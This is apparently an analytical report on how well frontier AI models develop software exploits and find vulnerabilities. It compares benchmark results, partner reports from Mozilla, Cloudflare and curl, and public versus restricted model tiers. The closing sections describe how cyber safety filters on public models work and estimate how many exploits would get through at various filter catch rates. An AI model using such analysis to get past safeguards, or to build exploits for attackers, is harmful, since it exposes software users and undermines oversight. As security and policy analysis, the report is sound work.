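| Stage reached, out of 41 flaws | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
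| Gained some control outside it | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran arbitrary code | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 widens at later stages of the attack. The other two models are nearly level at every stage, and their success rates drop at the sandbox, which Mythos Preview got past on about half the flaws. If models of equal ability had attempted the same number of flaws, the chance of a split as uneven as 18 to 0 would be below one in a million.

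Each run could last up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action, with no limit on cost. An average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have closed the gap, because the other models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left.

The gap between the models was much smaller on ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues gave each model two hours per flaw with standard defences turned off, then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on.

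| Exploits on ExploitGym | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the intended flaw | 15 | 54 | 120 | 157 |
| Through any flaw | 36 | 65 | 210 | 226 |
| Linux kernel only, intended flaw | 1 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Intended flaw, with standard defences on | 0 | 3 | 21 | 45 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% in the first row and 8% in the second. GPT-5.5 was ahead in the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and the hardest of the three kinds of target. With the defences on, Mythos Preview had more than twice as many successes as GPT-5.5.

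Mythos Preview's overall lead over GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models exploited 91 of the same flaws, while Mythos Preview alone exploited another 66 and GPT-5.5 alone exploited another 29. The testing conditions are a greater concern, because they differed in ways that may have favoured Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic state that all models ran with identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Nobody has published an estimate of how much difference the extra instructions made. The judging also differed. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 attempts, and only a Claude model judged whether those had used the intended flaw. For the other models, a GPT model judged as well, and people settled disagreements. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge was wrong on 2 of 58 attempts,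 both times by accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw. Correcting errors at that rate would remove only a few of Mythos Preview's successes.

These conditions matter little for the comparison with Opus 4.6, because the gap is tenfold and would probably have grown with a longer time limit. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped gaining after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour.

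### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Doubts about Mythos Preview began before anyone could compare it with GPT-5.5. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus thought the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic claimed, and quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Axios later used AISI's results for GPT-5.5 in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It compared GPT-5.5's two completions of The Last Ones with Mythos Preview's three, and concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the two models comparable and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

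This led some to argue that the leap had been hype, reasoning that if a publicly released model could do the same things, Anthropic had exaggerated what it was holding back. Epoch AI replied in June that some of the comparisons had used the early checkpoint and that several of the benchmarks cited were nearly saturated.

The reply about checkpoints is well documented. Before GPT-5.5 caught up, Anthropic's system card had already stated that outside testers assessed "an early snapshot", so the company didn't invent the explanation afterwards. AISI also describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger, though it is hard to tell from the ranges how much stronger, for the reasons given above. The use of an early checkpoint explains why people saw parity in April and May, but the later checkpoint's better results, from ten attempts per range, don't prove that parity had ended.

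Saturation explains some of the close scores. On Cybench, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks and Mythos Preview solved every one on all ten trials, so no model could have beaten it. Scores on AISI's easier levels were also saturated. Saturation doesn't explain the close scores on the expert-level tasks, where both models failed roughly three attempts in ten and a better model could have scored higher. Nor does it explain those on CAISI's CTF tasks, where GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead.

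Neither of Epoch AI's explanations fits well with the results on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's multi-stage test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, a figure Epoch AI took from an Anthropic post in June. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. Both models scored far below the maximum, and the June figure probably belongs to the stronger checkpoint. The test has only 11 scenarios, so noise could hide a larger true gap, but the result doesn't support the idea that one exists.

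Epoch AI concluded only that Mythos Preview led in developing exploits, and ExploitBench is strong evidence for that. The evidence does not support the broader claim that Mythos Preview was a much better hacker overall. The critics were right about puzzles, and neither side has enough data on multi-stage attacks, although results on the two ranges lean towards Mythos Preview.

Other evidence from real software supports the ExploitBench result. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 for days at a time against widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers. The model produced promising leads but no complete working exploit, and OpenAI said the main obstacle was judging which leads to develop and how. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did produce complete exploits for major browsers and operating systems. The two companies chose their own targets and methods, so the difference can't be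 quantified.

Even if GPT-5.5 had fully matched Mythos Preview, the step up from Opus 4.6 could still have been large, because GPT-5.5 could have improved just as much on its own predecessor. On ExploitGym it did improve a lot, from GPT-5.4's 54 successes to 120. But OpenAI reports that CAISI's experts probed GPT-5.5 by hand and saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and other global problems, put the chance that people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities at 50/50, and withdrew an earlier description of it as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. But he argued that if GPT-5.5 really was as good, people should worry more, because these abilities would be spreading faster.

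GPT-5.5 was generally available and about as able as Mythos Preview on many tests, but ordinary customers could not simply ask it for the same exploits. AISI tested a version with reduced refusals alongside the launch version. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on for ExploitGym and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88% of them before the model had taken any action.

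### The size of the step on each measure

The table shows the change from an Opus model to Mythos Preview, then compares Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. "Early" and "newer" refer to the two checkpoints.

| Measure | From Opus to Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI expert-level tasks | 49% to 69% (from Opus 4.7) | Level, within the margin of error |
| The Last Ones, average steps | 16 to 22 (early) | No average published in figures |
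| The Last Ones, completions in 10 | 0 to 3 (early) or 6 (newer) | 3 or 6 against 3 |
| Cooling Tower, completions in 10 | 0 to 3 (newer) | 3 against 0 |
| Firefox test, successes | 2 to 181 | Not compared |
| Firefox test, distinct flaws exploited | 1 to 4 | Not compared |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code | 0 to 18 of 41 (from Opus 4.7) | 18 against 0, or 1 with OpenAI's own tool |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw | 15 to 157 | 1.3 times as many |
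| CyScenarioBench | No score for Opus 4.6 or 4.7 | 29% against 26% |

Opus 4.6 is a better baseline than Opus 4.7 for measuring how far Anthropic's models had advanced in two months. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing some of Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. Part of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview may therefore be due to that deliberate reduction.

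The measures still disagree when the scores are converted to odds. The step to Claude Mythos Preview multiplied the odds of success by 2.3 on AISI's expert-level tasks, about 12 on ExploitGym and more than 300 on the Firefox test. If hacking were a single ability and each test contained similar tasks, the factors would be about the same.

Some of that spread comes from how the tests work. A broad test includes tasks that both models can do and tasks that neither can, which shrink the measured difference between them. The Firefox test behaves more like two tasks repeated 250 times, so a model that learns to do them goes from almost no successes to a large majority. Dollar totals can be just as sensitive to single tasks. On an updated version of SCONE-bench with 12 smart contracts, Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could take $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than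 the next-best Claude model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12.

The rest of the spread probably reflects the fact that some skills improved more than others. Opus 4.7 could already run the faulty code on every ExploitBench flaw and trigger more than half of the flaws, so there was limited room for progress at those stages. Almost all the new ability was in finishing an exploit, where earlier Claude models had scored close to zero. A reasonable central estimate is a tenfold increase in completed exploits over Opus 4.6, or sixfold if any route counts. On puzzles, the improvement was about as large as OpenAI's from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

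## Do newer models find more software flaws, or mainly exploit them better?

Newer models probably find more flaws than older ones for the same effort, but the public evidence doesn't show how many more. The number of recorded flaws rose enormously in spring 2026, when selected companies received Claude Mythos Preview and also began searching their code much harder.

### Counting without an answer key

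Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a program in daily use, so a model that reports 50 new ones may have found half of the total or a hundredth. A second model can't be tested fairly on the same program, because only the flaws that the first one missed will be left. Epoch AI thinks the closest thing to an unsaturated discovery benchmark may be a private Anthropic test, which also measures exploitation.

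The number of flaws also depends on how often anyone looks. Suppose a program has N flaws, and a model has probability p of noticing any given one each time it goes through the code. After k passes, on average:

flaws found = N × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Take an invented program with 300 flaws, an older model with a 1% chance per pass and a newer one with a 3% chance. After 50 passes each, the older model has found about 120 flaws and the newer one about 235, or twice as many. But if the older model made only 5 passes, because nobody was yet paying for large searches, it has found about 15, and the newer model looks 16 times as good. (Real flaws vary in difficulty, and some may be beyond the older model at any price. The formula ignores this.)

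### The spike at 21 organisations

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public register. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep growing because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

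The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but it also fits an increase in funding. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations the model, and OpenAI was funding its own programme, Daybreak. Credits pay for more passes through the code as well as for a better model. As Epoch AI points out, earlier models might have found the same flaws if someone had paid to run the search.

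The number of flaws covered by each CVE also varies. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company groups flaws it finds itself under shared CVEs, so three CVEs for Firefox 150 cover 316 separate bugs. Some browser makers issue no CVEs for flaws they find themselves. The number of discovered flaws could therefore have risen more than the number of CVEs, whatever the cause.

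### What the partners reported

The best-known comparison comes from Mozilla's announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview identified 271, about twelve times as many, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

Mozilla credits the improvement both to more capable models and to much better techniques for using them. After fixing a first batch of bugs that Anthropic sent in February, its engineers built their own harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. The harness had the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and Mozilla ran many copies in parallel. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6, which it said found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. It gave no number, so there is no Opus 4.6 count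 from the finished system to compare with the 271.

Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 came from other AI models in the same system, so those models accounted for about 37 fixes, more than Mozilla used to ship in a month. Mozilla thinks a better model improves every stage of the work, from spotting a bug to demonstrating it and explaining its impact. However, The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes the company as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

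Firefox still had undiscovered flaws in autumn. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 fixes in October for flaws found with OpenAI's tools. In November, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI attributed 81 discoveries to its GPT-6 Cyber model. The two counts may overlap. They don't establish that Mythos Preview couldn't have found these flaws, because Mozilla had said in May that it was searching only selected parts of the code and hadn't yet found all the flaws.

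The security company Palo Alto Networks provides an even less direct comparison. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 26 CVEs for May, covering 75 separate issues. The company usually has fewer than five CVEs a month. The 26 came from its first full AI scan of more than 130 products, which cleared a backlog that had built up over years. The company was testing three models, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and doesn't say which flaws each one found. It reports that different models found different flaws and recommends using several.

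The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare came closest to a controlled test. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview and other leading models on Cloudflare's own code, using the same harness. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but they tended to describe a bug well and then stop. Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious attack and proved that it worked. Cloudflare gives no counts by model and says a clean comparison is difficult. It had adapted the harness to Mythos Preview's strengths, which probably put the other models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts Cloudflare's total at 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

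In *Building AI defenses at scale*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says Mythos Preview was "more productive than previous models" on code that already underwent constant AI review, and needed less guidance from engineers. AWS gives no figures, and it sells access to the model. A researcher with early access similarly told Reuters that the model finds more "with a weaker prompt" than earlier models, in a story Insurance Journal carried as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The researcher added that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years".

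### One flaw in curl

The most sceptical report came from the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the results he received from a scan that someone else had run with Mythos Preview. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after a few hours' work curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI describes the other four as false positives, but Stenberg counts three false positives and one real bug with no security consequences.

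In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was meaningfully better and called the excitement "primarily marketing", though he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the industry thought the result reflected how well built curl is more than how capable the model is.

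Later counts make both readings less convincing. In late June, SecurityWeek reported that a new curl release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. One dated from March 2001 and involved how curl reuses connections, an area the Mythos Preview scan had listed as covered. Stenberg (2026) announced that October's release would fix 22 more, including one of high severity. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May.

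So curl still had many flaws in May that the earlier tools had not found. Another scan might have caught more, so a single scan can't establish Epoch AI's June suggestion that those tools had already found every flaw Mythos Preview could have found. The scan's one confirmed flaw was also not an unusually poor result. According to a June email from Stenberg (2026) to curl's followers, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues, one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

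### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, made the strongest claim that finding flaws doesn't require a frontier model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one worked out the whole problem in a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

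One obvious objection is that someone had already done the searching for the small models. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared their task to telling a needle from a single straw, rather than finding one in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models received detailed context and hints. Fort agrees that the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them.

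A follow-up test gives a better idea of how much the narrowing matters. Fort showed six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the corrected version, three times each. They flagged the flawed code 18 times out of 18, but also flagged the corrected code 12 times out of 18. At those rates, a model checking 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, would flag all 10 along with about 6,660 sound ones, or one real flaw in every 667 reports. Corrected code closely resembles flawed code, so the error rate on ordinary functions is probably much lower, but even a 1% rate would produce ten false alarms for each real flaw. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, got every run right, but it failed a different test that required it to recognise suspicious-looking code as safe.

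AISLE then built a simple tool that scans entire codebases with small models. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers the objection that small models can succeed only when someone points them to the right function. It doesn't show that small models find as many flaws as Mythos Preview, or as cheaply once people have checked the reports.

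AISLE sells the system, so it has a commercial reason to argue that, in Fort's words, "the moat is the system, not the model". Anthropic has the opposite incentive. AISLE also has results from outside its own tests. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with finding six of the 18 flaws that curl fixed in June. Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

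### Fewer false alarms

Someone has to check each report, so a model that finds real flaws can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. Mozilla abandoned early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 for this reason. The later systems work because the model can run tests to check whether a suspected flaw is real. A model that can build a working attack can discard many of its own mistakes before a person sees them. Better exploit development therefore leads to more usable discoveries, even if the model notices no more flaws than before.

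In practice, Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview produced fewer reports hedged with words like "possibly", gave clearer steps for reproducing bugs, and left reviewers with less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss them. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that about 30% of findings from the models Palo Alto Networks used were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its products.

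The invented example below shows how much the difference can matter. Both models find the same real flaws, one in ten of which is serious. The newer model raises fewer false alarms, and its reports take half as long to check. In the last column, it also ranks its findings well enough that half of the real flaws at the top of the list are serious.

| Invented figures | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, good ranking |
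|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to check one report | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of reports that are real flaws | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Checking hours per real flaw | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Share of real flaws checked that are serious | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Checking hours per serious flaw | 100 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus 10 hours to fix it | 110 | 22.5 | 12.5 |

With 450 hours available, the team fixes four serious flaws using the older model, 20 using the newer one, and 36 if the ranking is good. A raw count of flaws found would be the same for both models. Faster checking helps less once fixing takes most of the time. In the last row, good ranking cuts the checking time to a fifth but the total time by less than half.

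The false-alarm rate on Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of open-source software scans appears low, but it needs careful interpretation. On 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. "Valid" includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The figures also combine several Claude models, so they can't show whether, for example, Mythos 5 does better than Mythos Preview.

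A valid bug is often not a vulnerability. Also in November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 (91%) were real problems, but that the team accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low rate.

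The evidence for better severity ranking is weaker. Epoch AI lists it among Mythos Preview's advantages, and both Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks said that the model's ability to combine minor bugs helped them decide which to fix. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among findings in Anthropic's public ledger scored by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Some of that gap arises because Anthropic sends maintainers the findings that look most serious first, so they are more likely to see the ones Claude overrated than the ones it underrated. The figures don't cover any older model, so they don't show whether ranking has improved.

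Fixing flaws is now the slowest step. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few had been fixed and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic had already addressed the low number of patches in its May progress report, saying that most of the usual 90 days before publication still lay ahead, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

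By November, the 90 days had long passed for every flaw reported in May, and known patches had risen to 629. Even if all 629 had fixed flaws reported in May, about 60% of the flaws reported that month would still have had no known fix.

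## How far apart are Anthropic's public and restricted models?

At its launch in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was far better at developing exploits than the public Claude Opus 4.8, but only a little better than Mythos Preview. By late September, a newer Opus model matched the restricted models in Anthropic's own tests. Ordinary customers could use little of that improvement for offensive work, because Anthropic had put strict filters on the newer Opus models too.

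Comparing Anthropic's public and restricted models is simpler than comparing models from different developers, because Anthropic usually runs both through the same tests with the same tools. However, most of the results come from Anthropic testing its own models.

### One model with two levels of access

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, so any difference between them comes from the safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, who already had Mythos Preview, and put Fable 5 on general sale.

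Fable 5's cyber filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which Anthropic trained to recognise harmful cyber requests. The filter combines both results to determine whether to block the conversation. It also covers dual-use work, which could help an attacker or a defender.

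When Fable 5's safeguards trigger in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback. According to Anthropic's launch post, the safeguards, which also cover biology and some other subjects, trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8 for cyber tasks, and published no separate capability scores for it. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind, both models were suspended on 12 June, three days after launch, because of a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access.

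### The gap in June 2026

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Most of the scores below come from the system card, but Epoch AI took the CyScenarioBench scores from the launch post.

OSS-Fuzz, a private Anthropic test, is the only one of these tests that requires a model to find a flaw without being told where it is. The model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. It earns a low grade for crashing a program, a higher one for gaining some ability to write to the program's memory, and the top grade for taking control of what the program does next.

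In the last two columns, the first figure is the gap in percentage points and the second is the factor by which the odds of success rise.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 16.6% | 29.2% | 36.7% | 20.1 points, 2.9 | 7.5 points, 1.4 |
| ExploitBench, average share of capabilities | 40% | 69% | 78% | 38 points, 5.3 | 9 points, 1.6 |
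| Firefox test, working exploits | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% | 79.6 points, 79 | 17.6 points, 3.1 |
| OSS-Fuzz, crash or better | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 18.5 points, 2.5 | 3.3 points, 1.2 |
| OSS-Fuzz, memory write or better | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% | 14.2 points, 2.2 | 1.3 points, 1.1 |
| CyberGym | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 5.7 points, 1.5 | 0.7 points, 1.1 |

On every measure, the gap between the tiers is much larger than the gap between the two Mythos models. On a log-odds scale, Mythos Preview was between two thirds and nine tenths of the way from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 was well behind Mythos Preview despite coming out later, so age doesn't explain the gap between the tiers.

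The gap between the public and restricted models depends on how much of an exploit the model has to finish. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 68.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, a difference in odds of about four times. For a complete exploit, the odds differ by a factor of 79. That figure warrants the same caution as the April result on this test, where Mythos Preview's successes came almost entirely from two flaws. CyberGym, at the other extreme, was nearly saturated, and Anthropic dropped it from the next system card.

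Some of the gap may be deliberate. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, as a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks. Mowshowitz's review of its system card, *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness in cyber offence partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If so, the gap reflects a training decision as well as a difference in general ability, and another developer's public and restricted models could be much closer together.

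AISI independently tested both Mythos models, using early checkpoints of Mythos 5. It found them about equal on expert-level tasks, and each completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AISI also introduced a range called "Doing Life", which resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. Neither model completed it, although both reached step 21 of 23. These results fit Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as a modest improvement, but they don't clearly show any improvement on multi-stage attacks.

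### Opus 5 closes part of the gap

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 on 24 July and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The table combines figures from both, plus one Opus 4.8 figure from June.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| Firefox test, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
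| OSS-Fuzz, crash or better | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| CyScenarioBench, nine scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | Not in the card |

Opus 5 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Mythos 5's odds of a full exploit were 97 times those of Opus 4.8, but only 1.5 times those of Opus 5. The gap on the Firefox test was still wide, at a factor of seven. Mythos 5.1, a later restricted model, widened the gap on ExploitBench, where its odds were 3.7 times those of Opus 5. It failed the Firefox test only five times in 250, so that test can no longer measure much improvement.

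The public and restricted models found flaws at about the same rate. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each crashed the program on about 79 or 80% of some 830 OSS-Fuzz targets, and differences of about one percentage point are within the noise for a sample that size. The models may be equally good at finding flaws, or the remaining fifth of the targets may contain no flaw that any of them could reach. However, Mythos 5.1 exploits far more of the flaws it finds than the public model does.

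Anthropic reported a success rate of 61.5% for Opus 4.8 on this measure in June, but 38.5% in July. The two figures add up to 100%, so Anthropic probably printed the failure rate as the success rate in one of the cards. The June figure is more likely to be right because it appears in both the text and the chart caption. Discovery therefore probably rose by less than a third between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, rather than doubling as the July figure implies.

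The July CyScenarioBench scores cover nine scenarios, a different set from June's, so the two months' scores can't be compared directly. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both did better on the July set, where their odds of success were about 1.6 times as high. If Mythos Preview's odds rose by the same factor, its June score of 29.2% would become about 39%, which is above Opus 5's 33.7%. On this rough estimate, Opus 5 had not reached Mythos Preview's level on multi-stage attacks.

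AISI's ranges suggest a smaller gap. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts and got one step further in Doing Life than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. The ranges contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model can do well on them without the skill in exploit development that separates the tiers elsewhere. Ten attempts per model are also too few to rule out a moderate gap.

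ExploitGym adds little precision to this comparison. Anthropic first included it in a system card in July, describing Opus 5 as a substantial improvement over Opus 4.8 and close to Mythos 5 under a two-hour limit. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as better than Mythos 5. These results are not comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May, because Anthropic used 869 flaws where Cheng and colleagues had used 898, and each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

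### How long Opus takes to match Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Mythos 5.1 was better at exploit development than both earlier Mythos models, so Opus 5.5 presumably is too.

| Mythos result | First Opus model to match it | Delay |
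|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and on OSS-Fuzz crashes (7 April) | Opus 5 (24 July) | 3.5 months |
| Mythos Preview on completing exploits in the Firefox test and OSS-Fuzz | Opus 5.5 (22 September) | 5.5 months |
| Mythos 5 on exploit development (9 June) | Opus 5.5 | 3.5 months |
| Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations (1 September) | Opus 5.5 | 3 weeks |

The gap can reasonably be put at three and a half to five and a half months for the first two Mythos models. The three-week gap for Mythos 5.1 mostly reflects release timing, because Anthropic happened to release a new Opus soon after a new Mythos. If it had released them in the opposite order, the restricted tier would have appeared well ahead. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected "Mythos-level models" to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Opus 5.5 reached that level after four months, if the forecast refers to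 ability rather than what the safeguards allow.

The delays also start from each model's announcement, but Anthropic has each model for some time before announcing it. Outside testers were already evaluating the next restricted model, Mythos 5.2, by the time the public tier had caught up. METR (2026) dates its observations on a snapshot of that model to 23 September, one day after Opus 5.5 came out.

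METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its evaluation covered AI research, so it is only weak evidence that Mythos 5.2 also pulled ahead in hacking. It also compared Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.1 rather than Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the released models in the two tiers were roughly level for about seven weeks. The public tier is catching up with each restricted model in turn, but the evidence doesn't show that the restricted tier has stopped moving ahead.

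### What customers can actually use

Anthropic measured these abilities with safeguards off, but customers use the models with safeguards on. The filters on Opus 5 block nearly the same requests as those on Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 has the same policy as Opus 5. The main exception is searching source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has allowed for all users since Opus 5 because it considers this mostly defensive work. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which attackers more often encounter software. The public can use the newer models to find flaws in source code, a task at which the public and restricted models were already equally capable. The filters apply to exploit development, where the gap between the models had been largest.

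When Anthropic updated Fable to version 5.1, it kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback even though Opus 5 was available. Opus 5 would probably have blocked most of the same requests. As a result, the capability available to the public for blocked work stayed at its June level of 2 full exploits on ExploitBench, while the restricted level rose from 132 to 222. As long as the filters worked, the gap in what customers could use grew over the summer even though the gap in underlying ability was closing.

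How much that condition matters can be estimated with a weighted average. If the filter catches a share c of attempts and Opus 4.8 handles those, the expected number of exploits is:

exploits = c × (Opus 4.8's total) + (1 − c) × (Mythos 5's total)

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%. Opus 4.8's total was 2 exploits and Mythos 5's was 132, so the formula gives about 3 for Fable 5, about one more than Opus 4.8 alone. If the filter caught only 95% of runs, the figure would be 8 or 9, and at 90% it would be 15. Missed runs would produce more exploits if the model behind the filter were stronger. With Mythos 5.1, the formula gives about 24 exploits at a 90% catch rate.

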